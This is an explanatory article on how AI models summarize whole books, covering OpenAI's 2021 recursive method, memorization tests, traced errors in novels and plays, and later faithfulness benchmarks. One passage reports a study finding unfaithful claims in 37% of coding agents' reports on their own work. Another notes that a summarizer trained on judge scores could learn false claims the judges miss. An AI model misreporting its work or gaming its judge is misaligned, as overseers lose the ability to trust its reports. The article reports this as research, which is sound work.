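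Each model wrote five summaries of every book from memory and five from the full text. A judge, again GPT-4.1 or Gemini, compared each summary from memory with each one from the text, making 25 comparisons per book. A book's score rose by one each time the summary from memory won and fell by one each time it lost, so it could range from −25 to 25. A score of −21, for example, could mean that summaries from the text won 23 comparisons and summaries from memory won two.

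The full text won on average for both models, with both judges, and at both of the temperature settings tested. Many books scored below −20. But memory won in some or most of the configurations for four books:

- ***The Divine Comedy* and *Hamlet*:** scores were between 19 and 25 when Gemini wrote the summaries, but between −3 and −25 when GPT-4.1 did.
- ***Ulysses*:** most scores were positive, though they changed a lot with temperature.
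- ***The Count of Monte Cristo*:** some combinations of writer and judge gave scores above 20.

Fu and colleagues suggest that models lose track of the middle of very long texts and struggle with experimental ones. Length could explain the result for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, at close to half a million words, but not for *Hamlet*. Some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* stopped before the end of the poem, even though the model had room to write more. The summaries written from memory did better in that case partly because these full-text summaries were unfinished.

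The judging is the weakest part of the study. The judges had to choose which summary was more complete and included more of the plot, without being given the book. A summary could beat an accurate one by including an invented duel. GPT-4.1 also favored summaries written from memory more than Gemini did. Fu and colleagues read some summaries of the four unusual books and generally agreed with the judges, but they didn't report a similar check for the other 21.

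The full-text condition didn't exclude memory, either. A model can recognize *Hamlet* without its title, and an instruction to ignore its memory of the play may have little effect. The study therefore compares memory alone with memory plus the text. It shows that the text usually adds something, but not how good the summaries would have been without any memory of the books.

### Results that memory can't easily explain

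The 175-billion-parameter model's lead over T5 on BookSum is hard to interpret, because a much larger model can also memorize much more. The 6-billion-parameter model gives a fairer comparison because it was about half the size of T5. It scored twice as high as T5 on BERTScore, and better memorization is less likely to explain that lead. But it scored almost 3 points lower on ROUGE-1, so which model did better depends on the metric.

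Comparisons between versions of the same model are more reliable. The first-subtree and full-tree models both started from the same GPT-3 model, so they began with the same information about the books from pretraining. Their similar scores on both tests support the finding from the whole-book ratings that training on the full tree added little. The depth 1 and final summaries compared on NarrativeQA also came from a single model, so the gap between their scores is good evidence that the last step loses useful details.

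Testing whether the method works on books the model doesn't already know requires unseen books, such as the 2020 releases in the main evaluation. Even then, the model's memory affected its summary of *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy. A labeler noticed that the model had added characters from the trilogy who don't appear in the prequel. This kind of memory tends to produce mistakes that a reader can catch when the book is new, but with a famous book it often produces true statements, which look the same as those the model got from reading. Models trained on more recent data may have seen the 2020 books, so later studies have had to find newer ones.

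## Errors traced through individual books

Individual mistakes can help show where a summary went wrong, because a reader can compare a false statement with the book and sometimes with the intermediate summaries. A low rating shows only that readers found the summary poor.

### The labelers' list of faults

Wu and colleagues listed the problems that labelers reported, roughly in order of frequency and severity:

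1. The model confused characters. It credited one person's actions to another, got relationships wrong, and sometimes gave the main character the name of a minor one, or even of the author.
2. It missed essential points and kept unconnected minor details. Some science fiction and fantasy was especially hard, because the model failed to work in how the invented world operated.
3. It stayed close to specific events. It tended not to describe characters' states of mind or the author's intent, or to reduce a long chain of events to one.
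4. It concentrated on earlier material.
5. It handled flashbacks and changes of scene badly, as in Matt Haig's *The Midnight Library*, where other universes interrupt the story.
6. Occasionally it picked a quotation that misrepresented someone, such as the words of a character who was pretending to be someone else.

The list has no counts, and its order combines how common a fault was with how much harm it did. Single cases are weaker evidence of how common a fault is, because people pass on striking mistakes and readers outside OpenAI found theirs mostly in famous books. The paper's appendix has only five examples, which the team picked at random from books that had a summary with a particular score. Measuring an error rate requires checking claims one by one, as Kim and colleagues later did for newer models. In their best result, 90% of claims were reliable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's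 Claude 3 beats OpenAI's GPT-4 at text summarization*.

Individual cases are more useful for finding out how mistakes arise. Those from this project suggest four causes: passages that lack context, details lost at each round of summarizing, mistakes carried from lower-level summaries into higher ones, and themes spread too thinly for any one summary to include. Many bad sentences have more than one of these causes.

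### A dance that became a marriage proposal

In one passage of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that the request is for a dance. The model was given only that passage, and wrote that the request was for "her hand in marriage".

This is a reasonable reading of a page or two on its own. The previous context could have helped only if the model's earlier summaries had mentioned the dancing, and the model could not see anything later in the chapter. Wu and colleagues call this a general weakness of their setup, since the model must write each summary from local context without having read the rest of the book.

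"Recursive Summarization of Entire Books with Human Feedback" describes the mistake only at the leaf, where a request for a dance became a marriage proposal, and doesn't say whether it reached the final summary. There is some reason to expect such mistakes to carry into higher-level summaries. The next level would probably drop a request for a dance as too minor, but a labeler comparing two summaries at height 1 would want a marriage proposal included. The false proposal would also look quite normal among the novel's real ones.

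A summary of the first *Harry Potter* book, which the paper prints in full, opens with a mistake of this kind by stating that Harry's parents died in a car crash. That is the lie his aunt and uncle tell him, and Hagrid corrects it several chapters later. A leaf summary that reported the crash as fact could have matched its passage, giving a labeler no reason to mark it down. Fixing the error required comparing summaries at a higher level and using the later account where they conflicted. The final summary includes Hagrid's news that Harry is a wizard but omits his correction about the parents' deaths. It also has Harry "realize" that Snape is after the Sorcerer's Stone, which is Harry's mistaken theory for most of the book.

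Mystery novels depend on this sort of reversal, and Wu and colleagues name them as a likely problem for the method.

Missing context probably explains some of the wrong names too. Jennifer Weiner's *Big Summer* is about Daphne Berg, an influencer who agrees to promote Leela Thakoon's clothing line. A summary by the behavioral cloning model omits Daphne's name and begins with a woman named Christina, who has a baby and settles in a cottage. Leela then hires Christina, who announces the news on Instagram.

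When a woman narrates in the first person, a passage may never give her name, and the only woman's name available to the model may come from its summary of an earlier scene. Once the model uses that name for the narrator, the new summary becomes part of the previous context and makes the same mistake more likely in the next passage. A summary that consistently uses the wrong name can still be easy to follow, and readers gave this one 2.5 for accuracy but 4.5 for coherence.

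### Details lost at each level

For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the best of six summaries by the 175-billion-parameter reinforcement-learning models opens with Obama winning the presidency in 2008. It then covers the economic crisis, the Affordable Care Act, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, and ends with Obama wondering whether other parts of government could achieve the same unity of effort. The summary leaves out his childhood, his marriage, his time in the Senate and the primary campaign against Hillary Clinton, all of which the best human summary includes.

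The best of nine behavioral cloning summaries mentions that Obama is writing about his experiences as president. It then moves from his doubts about the government as a student, to a 1992 voter project, to a woman named Laura with advanced breast cancer, to American policy in the Middle East. It never explains who Laura is. Her story probably had a clear purpose in its original passage, and a leaf summary could reasonably include it, but the model carried the detail into the final summary without the reason for it.

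Labelers also reported a summary of the memoir that never mentioned Obama's presidency. Nearly everything in the second half of the book depends on that fact, and a good summarizer would have had many chances to include it, so a mistake at a single step is unlikely to explain the omission.

Omissions can be just as serious in a summary with a middling score. Brit Bennett's *The Vanishing Half* follows light-skinned Black twins, one of whom, Stella, hides her background from her white husband. A reinforcement-learning summary that scored 4 mentions that Stella lied to him about how her parents died and that her niece enjoys searching for tiny nerves in a laboratory, but it omits that Stella is passing as white. The behavioral cloning summary printed beside it scored half a point lower, yet it states that Stella "became white", so a GPT-3 model was able to find this fact.

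Omissions compound over the four levels of a typical tree, just as false statements do. In a toy calculation, suppose that an important detail has a probability of 0.8 of surviving each summary. If the steps are independent, the chance of surviving all four is

```
0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41
```

Only 41% of such details would reach the final summary if each step kept 80% of those it received. The 80% figure is invented.

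In practice, the steps aren't independent. The same model writes the summaries at every level, and labelers train it with the same criteria, so a detail that seems important at one level will often seem important at the next. Suppose half of the details are certain to survive and the other half have a 0.6 probability of surviving each step. The average survival rate at the first step is still 0.8, but after four steps about 56% of the details remain (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6⁴). Books also repeat their main facts, so a detail lost from one passage may survive through another.

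Dependence on the previous context can also do harm, because one wrong name there can carry over into a run of neighboring summaries, as seems to have happened with Daphne. If the model drops a fact needed to understand a later event, it may misjudge that event too. A lost detail can't return in a higher-level summary unless the model recalls it from its original training or guesses it.

Favoring early material can also cause a summary to omit a book's ending. A reinforcement-learning summary of *Big Summer* that scored 5 follows the murder investigation closely, then stops with Leela pointing a gun at Daphne. In the book, Daphne overpowers her. Wu and colleagues don't explain why the models favored early material, but it may be because much of the training used only the openings of books. The tendency wasn't uniform, since the best summary of *A Promised Land* favored later material.

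### The poison in *Romeo and Juliet*

The final summary in OpenAI's sample tree for *Romeo and Juliet* contains the sentence "Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave." In the play, Romeo believes Juliet is already dead and buys the poison to kill himself.

A reader on an online forum found a likely source of the mistake in two lines that Romeo speaks to the poison. He calls it a cordial, a medicinal drink, and tells it to "go with me / To Juliet's grave; for there must I use thee". "Thee" is the poison. Someone who missed that, and who didn't know why Romeo was going to the grave, could take Juliet to be the intended victim.

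The two lines contain 17 words, less than 0.1% of the play. The false sentence takes up nine of the 116 words that Dynamically Typed gives for the final summary, or about 8%, close to the reader's estimate of a tenth. The poison leads directly to Romeo's death and belongs in a short summary, so this growth isn't a fault in itself. The reader attributed the error to one snippet growing without enough of its surrounding text to correct the meaning.

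The reader compared the final sentence directly with the play, so it is uncertain at which level the mistake occurred. "Use" could have become "kill" at any of three steps in this tree. If the model misread the lines when it wrote the leaf summary, both steps above may have been faithful to their input, and labelers following their instructions would have approved them. If the leaf summary correctly reported that Romeo bought poison to use at Juliet's grave, the model added the victim at one of the higher steps, where a labeler could have caught the change by comparing the summary with its input.

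The sentence is odd even to someone who doesn't know the play, because people usually don't have a grave until they die. But if the input contained the claim, both summaries a labeler compared might well repeat it. GPT-3's memory of one of the best-known plots in English did not prevent the mistake either.

A misreading in a lower-level summary does little damage if the next level drops it. Praxis quotes one such summary, of the balcony scene, in which Juliet asks whether he is Romeo and a Montague, and "Romeo says that he is neither." In Shakespeare's text, Romeo offers to be neither if Juliet dislikes either name, so the model reported a conditional offer as a denial. Further summarizing removes mistakes along with facts, and the mistakes most likely to remain are those that look like major events.

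Higher-level summaries can also take two accounts of the same event from lower-level ones. Yaa Gyasi's *Transcendent Kingdom* is told out of chronological order and follows Gifty, a neuroscientist whose brother Nana died of an overdose. A reinforcement-learning summary that scored 3 appears to describe his death twice. In one paragraph, Gifty's brother is called Buzz and dies of a heroin overdose three months after their parents came to America. In the next, Nana hurts himself playing basketball, becomes addicted to OxyContin and dies of a heroin overdose.

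A book that jumps around in time can mention a man's death early and tell the full story much later. If the two leaf summaries call him by different names, the joined text appears to describe the deaths of two men, and a summary that reports both is accurate to its input but wrong about the book. Wu and colleagues suspected that joining summaries made confusion between characters worse. More generally, they found that errors at lower levels compound at each higher-level task.

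### *Frankenstein* without its point

Another forum reader thought an OpenAI summary of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* was extremely accurate but didn't convey what the book is about.

The reader did not specify which OpenAI system wrote the *Frankenstein* summary, but it almost certainly came from the 2021 book project. The 2020 system from Stiennon and colleagues summarized Reddit posts and news articles, while OpenAI took its 2021 samples from public domain books, which include *Frankenstein*. The summary also gives a character the author's name, one of the stranger errors on the labelers' list.

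The first sentence of the *Frankenstein* summary says that Mary Shelley rescues a stranger from a drifting sledge. According to the Morgan Library & Museum's *A Plot Synopsis of Frankenstein*, the rescuer is Robert Walton, a captain on an Arctic expedition who describes the stranger in letters to his sister. The stranger is Victor Frankenstein, but the summary calls him "the stranger", then "the narrator", then "Victor", without indicating that they are the same man. The summary is therefore less accurate than the reader thought, and someone new to the story could easily mistake him for three people.

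The reader mainly objected to what the summary leaves out. A person asked about *Frankenstein* would mention a scientist who makes a monster that terrorizes his family, and perhaps the moral about meddling with powers he can't control. The summary touches on this in its second sentence, where a desire for knowledge has driven the stranger mad, but the rest is a series of accusations, bargains and murders with no stated connection to that desire.

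Losing a theme differs from losing a detail because a theme may not be in any single passage. Wu and colleagues give the example of small signs that love or resentment is building up, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. Suppose that a novel's main subject is a failing marriage, and 40 of its 200 passages each contain one cold remark between the husband and wife. The model may follow the labelers' criteria when it omits the remark from each leaf summary, but it then has nothing at height 1 from which to infer that the marriage is failing.

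The forum reader retold the novel as an accident with a paper-clip maximizer, an imagined AI that turns everything, including people, into paper clips. The retelling mentions a missing friend and a mysterious pile of paper clips but doesn't state the obvious warning, though the reader admitted that someone could still infer that something had gone wrong. The parody shows why someone who relies on summaries might want more than a correct list of events. The reader's suggestion that a model which misses the moral is "not aligned" goes further than the evidence. The labelers treated abstraction as a secondary criterion, and a model of limited ability would produce the same kind of summary whatever its training had rewarded.

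### What better cuts or more training could fix

A learned way of dividing the text could help most where context is missing. For example, it might keep a whole ball in one section, so that a request for someone's hand appears alongside the dancing. Better division is not enough when the missing context is far away in the book. In a forum discussion of the paper, a project member gave the example of a character who appears in the second chapter but not in the summary of the first. The system could generate a question about who the character is and pass it to a model that has been given the first chapter. In hindsight, the project member thought the team should probably have started with more complicated decompositions like this.

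Themes are harder to recover this way, because someone has to think of the question. Asking how a marriage changes over a novel would recover the cold remarks, but little in summaries that omit them would prompt that question. Wu and colleagues left open which kinds of task people can usefully divide.

More training could improve the choice of details. When the joined summaries mention Obama's presidency but the new summary doesn't, a labeler can notice the omission and prefer a version that mentions the presidency. Wu and colleagues also acknowledged that their summaries often read like lists of events. They wrote that more reinforcement learning on the final summary could in theory fix this, but they found training at the higher levels difficult in practice.

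Training a model to summarize its input can't remove a mistake already in that input, and a better-trained model will repeat the mistake more reliably. More training on the leaf tasks, which summarize passages of the book itself, would make such mistakes rarer.

Wu and colleagues would have liked to let labelers consult the book, and conceded that this might have limited the accumulation of errors. The reward for the final summary would then have depended on whether it matched the book. They thought access to the book would be especially useful if the model could also answer questions about the text. They advised against using their existing models where accuracy was essential.

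Even a labeler with the book at hand would need a reason to open it. A labeler might check Gyasi's novel if a summary mentioned two overdoses in one family, but probably would not check a Jane Austen novel if a summary mentioned a marriage proposal.

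## What readers found in later summaries made the same way

OpenAI published samples of the book project's summaries but not the model that wrote them, its code or its training data. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that OpenAI had no plans to make the model public or open source. Later researchers instead rebuilt the tree of summaries by giving stronger models written instructions, without training them further.

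In *BooookScore*, Chang and colleagues call this method hierarchical merging. The recursion is the same as in 2021, but the model uses three prompts: one for summarizing a passage, one for merging summaries, and one for merging summaries while using earlier merged summaries as context.

The prompted version drops the human feedback, so nobody writes demonstrations or compares summaries for the task, and there is no reward model. It also drops the previous context at the lowest level, so the model summarizes a passage from late in the book without knowing what came before. These studies therefore test the tree as a way of summarizing books, but not whether people who haven't read a book can train a model to summarize it.

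### Merged summaries and running summaries

Chang and colleagues compared the tree with a running summary, which they call incremental updating. The model reads the book in order, one passage at a time, and revises a single summary of everything so far. When the summary grows past its limit, the model compresses it. The model always has an account of earlier events when it reads a new passage, so this method might seem better suited to a novel.

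They had GPT-4 summarize 100 new books both ways, using passages of 4,096 tokens and a limit of 1,200 tokens for the summary. The four annotators marked 1,193 confusing places, 840 in the running summaries and 353 in the merged ones. Chang and colleagues sorted the errors into eight types:

| Type of error | Running summary, per 100 sentences | Merged summary, per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Person or thing mentioned but not explained | 7.3 | 3.7 |
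| Event mentioned without key details | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Missing reason or motive | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Sudden jump in time or perspective | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Repetition | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Irrelevant detail | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Contradiction | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unclear or faulty language | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The running summaries had 2.4 times as many errors in total but only about 1.7 times as many per sentence, which implies they were also longer. Most of the difference comes from missing explanations. For example, one summary introduced "a mysterious man" and never identified him. Contradictions were about equally common with both methods. In one contradiction, a character officiates at the wedding of his brother and a woman the annotator understood to be their mother.

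Chang and colleagues think the running summary does worse because the instructions for updating it are harder to follow. At every step, the model must decide what to add, what to discard and whether to reorganize the rest. The books averaged 190,000 tokens, so GPT-4 had to do this about 46 times per book.

A test with Anthropic's Claude 2 supports this explanation. An automatic check found no errors in 78.6% of the sentences in its running summaries when the passages were 2,048 tokens long. This rose to 90.9% with passages of 88,000 tokens, which cut the number of updates to about three. The merged summaries scored about 91% with short passages and 90% with long ones.

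The annotators compared 100 pairs of summaries and preferred the running summary for detail 83% of the time and the merged one 11% of the time. They preferred the merged summary for structure, 59% to 35%, and overall, 54% to 44%, though the overall difference could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. Both methods remain in use, and *BookAsSumQA* (2025), a test of summaries that focus on one aspect of a story, adopts both from *BooookScore*.

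The annotators read only the summaries, so they could not mark characters a summary left out. Merged summaries are less detailed, so part of their advantage may come from leaving out people and events that would have needed explaining.

### Claims checked by people who knew the books

Kim and colleagues brought the books back into the evaluation with *FABLES*. Five models summarized 26 books, mostly novels from 2023 and 2024, by hierarchical merging. GPT-4 then split the summaries into 3,158 separate claims. Annotators who had already read the books judged each claim and quoted evidence where they could:

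| Model | Passage size in tokens | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% |

The annotators could not verify the remaining claims, which were between 0.4% and 4.1% of each model's total.

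Claude 3 Opus's lead is weak evidence about how well the tree works. The books averaged about 121,000 tokens, so Claude could often read one whole and had little or nothing to merge. GPT-4's result is better evidence because it had to summarize and combine about 60 passages for an average book, and almost four-fifths of the claims in its final summaries were faithful. Larger passages don't guarantee better accuracy, since GPT-4 Turbo read up to 100,000 tokens at a time and made more false claims than GPT-4. But these are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of passage size.

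Some of the mistakes came from acknowledgments, author biographies and other material around the story, which the 2021 system was meant to exclude but Kim and colleagues left in. For every model except Claude, this material affected between 19% and 35% of the summaries. Some summaries mixed up characters with people named at the back of the book. One described the story as being about the digital age, apparently because the last pages listed the author's social media accounts. The labelers in 2021 had written empty summaries for such passages, which gave their model examples that a prompted model lacks.

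Kim and colleagues examined 205 of the unfaithful claims. About 39% misdescribed a character's situation or a relationship, and 32% misreported an event. Refuting 50.2% of the claims required indirect reasoning, while the book directly contradicted only 37%.

Claims in a summary can be difficult to check. In one summary of R. F. Kuang's *Yellowface*, a dead novelist's mother discovers that the narrator has sold the novelist's manuscript and confronts the narrator about it. The confrontation never happens in the book, but no single passage has to state this, so a reader can reject the claim only by knowing the rest of the book. Another summary gave the wrong reason for a man becoming a murder suspect. It attributed the suspicion to how meticulous the killings were, but in the book he was a suspect because he had abused his former girlfriend.

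In their general comments, annotators also complained of missing information in 52% of Claude's summaries and 85% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Depending on the model, between a third and two-thirds of the summaries left out key events.

### From early material to endings

The 2021 model tended to favor material from early in a book. Kim and colleagues found that two of the models they tested instead gave too much weight to the ending, Claude 3 Opus in at least 20% of its summaries and GPT-4 Turbo in 7.7%. Chang and colleagues had noticed something similar in Claude 2. Given 88,000-token passages of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda, it wrote a summary that left out the entire first generation.

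All three models processed very long passages at once, so the change probably comes from how they handle long inputs rather than from how the tree combines summaries.

Newer models that read without a tree of summaries still favor endings. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) collected summaries of 150 public-domain novels from nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They matched each sentence to the chapters it described and did the same for the novels' plot summaries on Wikipedia. The models' summaries emphasized the ends of the novels more than the human-written ones did. Another model did the matching and made some errors, but this is still firmer evidence than the comments in *FABLES* because it compares human and model summaries of the same books.

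### What each kind of evaluation can detect

Two other mistakes about *A History of Burning* show that which errors evaluators can find depends on what they read. Claude 2 gave the wrong name for the mother of a character called Hari. GPT-4 described Hari's parentage correctly in one part of its summary and incorrectly in another. Someone who reads only the summaries can notice GPT-4's contradiction but has no reason to doubt Claude 2's clearly worded mistake. A reader who checks each claim against the book can catch both.

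Checking a summary's claims doesn't reveal that the first generation is missing, because a summary that leaves people out makes no false claim about them. Kim and colleagues had to rely on general comments to find such gaps. A vague summary can also avoid mistakes by claiming very little. By the count in their appendix, only four of the 130 summaries were entirely faithful. Two of those came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that annotators criticized most often for omissions, and none came from Claude.

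Wu and colleagues collected ratings from 1 to 7 that cover both false statements and omissions, but a low score doesn't show which sentence is false or which chapter is missing.

| Evaluation | What the evaluator knows | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence (*BooookScore*) | The summary only | Confusing or contradictory passages | Clear but false statements; complete omissions |
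| Claims (*FABLES*) | The book and a list of claims | Particular false statements | Omissions, unless the reader comments on them |
| Rating from 1 to 7 (2021) | The book and the whole summary | Overall quality, including omissions | The location and cause of a fault |

The three studies also used different books and models, so their results can't be combined to show how much more faithful GPT-4's recursive summaries were than those from 2021. Neither later study included the 2021 model, so it is still unknown how the same model would perform this task with and without training on human feedback.

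### Automatic checks for false claims

In the 2021 project, a labeler judging a higher-level summary couldn't tell whether the summaries below it were true. A model that reliably checked claims against the book could flag false ones for the labeler without anyone spending 12 hours reading.

Automatic checks can already find confusing sentences fairly well. *BooookScore* has GPT-4 check a summary sentence by sentence for the eight types of error. People agreed with 78.2% of the problems GPT-4 marked and 79.7% of those marked by human annotators. However, this check uses only the summary, not the book.

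Kim and colleagues tested the harder task on seven books, with 654 faithful claims and 69 unfaithful ones. They measured how well a model found the unfaithful claims with the F1 score:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the model flags. A perfect checker scores 100. A checker that flagged every claim in this set would score about 17.

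| Judge | Evidence provided | F1 on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 16.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Five passages found by a search program | 24.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations chosen by the annotators | 25.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The whole book | 38.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | The whole book | 58.2 |

Claude also scored 95.5 on the faithful claims. Together, its two scores imply that it caught about 41 of the 69 false claims and wrongly flagged about 31 true ones. A labeler relying on it would have missed about two in five false claims, and more than 40% of its warnings would have been false alarms.

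Even the readers' own quotations helped GPT-4 Turbo less than the whole book did. The quotations were often short and referred to characters only as "he" or "she", so they made little sense out of context. About three-quarters of the false claims that the judges accepted required combining information from different parts of the book, compared with 63% of all false claims about the seven books.

The automatic check also saved almost no money at the time. Claude cost about $1,070 for 723 claims, or $1.48 each, while the human annotators in the full study cost about $1.65 per claim. Model prices have changed a great deal since early 2024.

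Claude also failed to flag any of the false claims in its own summaries. Kim and colleagues warn that there were too few of these claims to draw a firm conclusion, but the result suggests a risk in using the same model to write summaries and to check them. If the model misreads a scene when writing the summary, it may misread it again for the same reason when checking the claim.

Kim and colleagues suggest that better judges could eventually provide the reward for training summarizers. The judges would first have to be much more accurate, because a summarizer trained on their scores could learn to make the kinds of false claims that the judges miss.

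### Detection in 2026

Newer models have not solved the problem. *LongNovel* (August 2026) is a benchmark that uses texts of about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 100,000 tokens, taken from 29 Chinese novels and from the English chapters in BookSum. Its test set has 600 summaries, half of which contain errors. Models made some of these errors on their own. Others were planted by having a model rewrite an accurate human summary to include a particular kind of error.

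The judge receives the text and a whole summary, then scores how consistent they are. The main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty summaries that the judge rejects and the share of sound ones that it accepts. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 95% confidence interval at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 83% | 75–90% |
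| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5% | 74% | 65–82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 67% | 58–76% |

Most models did worse on longer texts, though DeepSeek-v4-flash did not. Asking Claude to reason step by step raised its score at the longest length from 67% to 75%, but the same request lowered an older DeepSeek model's score. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gained more from training on thousands of the benchmark's other examples, rising from 48% to 76%. Those examples contained errors produced in the same ways as the errors in the test, so the model may do less well on other kinds.

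These percentages don't show progress from 58.2. Claude 3 Opus's result in *FABLES* converts to a balanced accuracy of about 77%, higher than GPT-5.2-chat's score at 100,000 tokens. But Claude 3 Opus judged one claim at a time, and most of the claims were true. A judge in *LongNovel* has to find any serious error in a summary of up to about 1,500 words, and half the summaries are faulty. *LongNovel* also didn't test the strongest models available by the end of 2026, which may do better.

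GPT-5.2-chat identified 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the cases where a summary put events in the wrong order. False causes were also among the hardest errors for all the models. Liu and colleagues describe a similar pattern in research on summarization more broadly, where existing checks can catch a swapped name or a missing "not" but don't reliably detect reversed causes or reordered events. These weaknesses are serious when checking summaries of novels, because the wrong order or motive can change the whole story even if every name and event is correct.

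Checkers have done better on reports about computer code. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (November 2026) examined 435 reports in which AI coding agents described their own work, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of them. Its detector of unfaithful claims reached an F1 score of 88.9, against 67.9 for a baseline method. In one case, an agent reported that a web page loaded more items automatically during scrolling, and the detector found that the user had to press a button. A checker can look up a specific feature like this in the code, while a claim about why a character left home may depend on hints from all over a novel.

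## Experiments that restore the source text or read the book whole

The 2021 model worked only from summaries at every level of the tree above the leaves, partly because its context window was short. Researchers using models with larger windows have since tried sending passages of the book up the tree or giving the model the whole book at once.

### Passages carried up the tree

In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Litu Ou and Mirella Lapata tested the first approach on 194 novels published after 2022 and 151 US federal court records, all longer than 100,000 tokens. They split each text into chunks of 8,000 tokens, so an average novel had about 17 leaves. Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters wrote the summaries from prompts alone.

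Ou and Lapata compared three ways of choosing passages to send up the tree:

- **Extract:** a separate model, trained to pick out important sentences, selects up to 20 of them.
- **Retrieve:** a search program uses the summary of a chunk as its query and finds the 100-token passages whose words match it best.
- **Cite:** Llama receives the chunk as numbered passages and cites them after each sentence of its summary. The most-cited passages go forward.

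They also compared two ways of using the passages. In the "replace" versions, the passages take the place of the summaries at the next level. In the "support" versions, the model receives both and uses the passages as evidence while merging the summaries. If a leaf summary says Tom lent Anna money when she lent it to him, a support version could correct the mistake, as long as one of the chosen passages includes the loan. Higher levels choose only from passages the level below kept, so a passage dropped at the start can't return.

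These are the 70-billion-parameter model's scores on the novels:

| Method | AlignScore (against the book) | PRISMA (against an expert summary) |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass, truncated | 57.9 | 35.2 |
| Plain merging | 57.8 | 42.2 |
| Extract, support | 58.5 | 45.6 |
| Retrieve, support | 59.3 | 44.3 |
| Cite, support | 57.0 | 40.8 |
| Extract, replace | 59.7 | 23.5 |
| Retrieve, replace | 66.7 | 25.4 |
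| Cite, replace | 78.4 | 21.8 |

PRISMA breaks the model's summary and an expert's plot summary into single facts. It then combines the share of the model's facts that the expert's summary supports with the share of the expert's facts that the model's summary includes. On novels, extract with support scored highest with both models, but its lead was smaller with the smaller model, where it scored 39.2 against 37.8 for plain merging and 33.2 for the single pass. On court records, the larger model scored about the same with retrieve (49.8) and extract (49.7) as support, and lower with plain merging (48.2).

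The two measures rank the methods almost in opposite order. AlignScore measures how well the source text supports each part of the summary, so a sentence copied or nearly copied from the book scores well whether or not it matters to the plot. The replace versions build their summaries from the book's wording, and Ou and Lapata found that these summaries often focused on casual dialogue and scene descriptions. This is why Cite with replace had the highest AlignScore and the lowest PRISMA score.

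Quoted passages also take up more space than summaries of the same events. When Ou and Lapata gave the smaller model four times as much room for passages, its PRISMA score for retrieve with replace rose from 23.3 to 27.9, still far below the 38.4 for retrieve with support with the original amount of room.

A check of individual claims about one novel, Lucy Score's *Things We Hide from the Light*, agreed with PRISMA. The book fully supported 72.7% of the claims from extract with support, 59.1% from plain merging and 48.8% from extract with replace. The first two percentages are consistent with 22 claims each, in which case they differ by only three claims. The PRISMA gain over plain merging is better evidence for adding passages, because it appeared for both model sizes and both kinds of document, though it was small. The gain depended on choosing the passages well, since cite with support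 did worse than plain merging.

Retrieving passages from the book can help more when a summary has a narrower purpose. *BookAsSumQA* evaluated 300-token summaries of 30 books, each summary focused on an aspect such as romance or mystery, by testing whether a model could answer questions from them. For books under 20,000 words, merging scored higher on ROUGE-1 than a simple retrieval system (25.66 to 22.09), but for books over 200,000 words the two were nearly equal (20.50 and 20.55). A search for passages about romance has a much more definite target than a search for passages that cover the plot of a whole novel.

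### Which chapters reach the summary

For the single pass in their experiment, Ou and Lapata cut off the end of any novel that didn't fit in Llama's 128,000-token window. A novel of average length lost less than 5% of its text. Longer novels lost more, but truncation probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the single pass and merging. The model may also have used the text it did receive less well.

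Newer models have context windows long enough to avoid the truncation. The models that Fu and colleagues tested could take in all of *The Count of Monte Cristo*, at nearly 600,000 tokens. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke and colleagues traced models' summaries back to the chapters they describe, to find out how evenly models use a whole novel. The 150 novels averaged 147,000 tokens, and the longest had 488,000. Nine models summarized each novel four times, using either the full text or only the title and author, with or without Wikipedia's advice on writing plot summaries, for a total of 5,400 summaries.

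To match a summary's sentences to chapters, another model received the numbered sentences with one chapter at a time and listed those that described that chapter. Hicke and colleagues did not give it the whole novel because it might then have had the same trouble with long inputs that they wanted to measure. Two experts matched sentences to chapters by hand for four novels, and the model Hicke and colleagues chose, GPT-OSS-120b, reached an F1 score of 80 against the experts' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88 but would have cost much more. Individual matches by GPT-OSS-120b are therefore often wrong, though averages over 150 novels are steadier.

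| Summaries | Average tokens | Chapters skipped | Average position in the novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 990 | 22% | 0.54 |
| GPT 5.4 | 1,187 | 17% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 696 | 24% | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 225 | 43% | 0.55 |
| All models, full text | 763 | 27% | 0.57 |
| All models, title and author only | 477 | 42% | 0.53 |

Positions run from 0 at the start of the novel to 1 at the end. The rows for single models average all four kinds of prompt, and the last two rows leave out the prompts with Wikipedia's advice.

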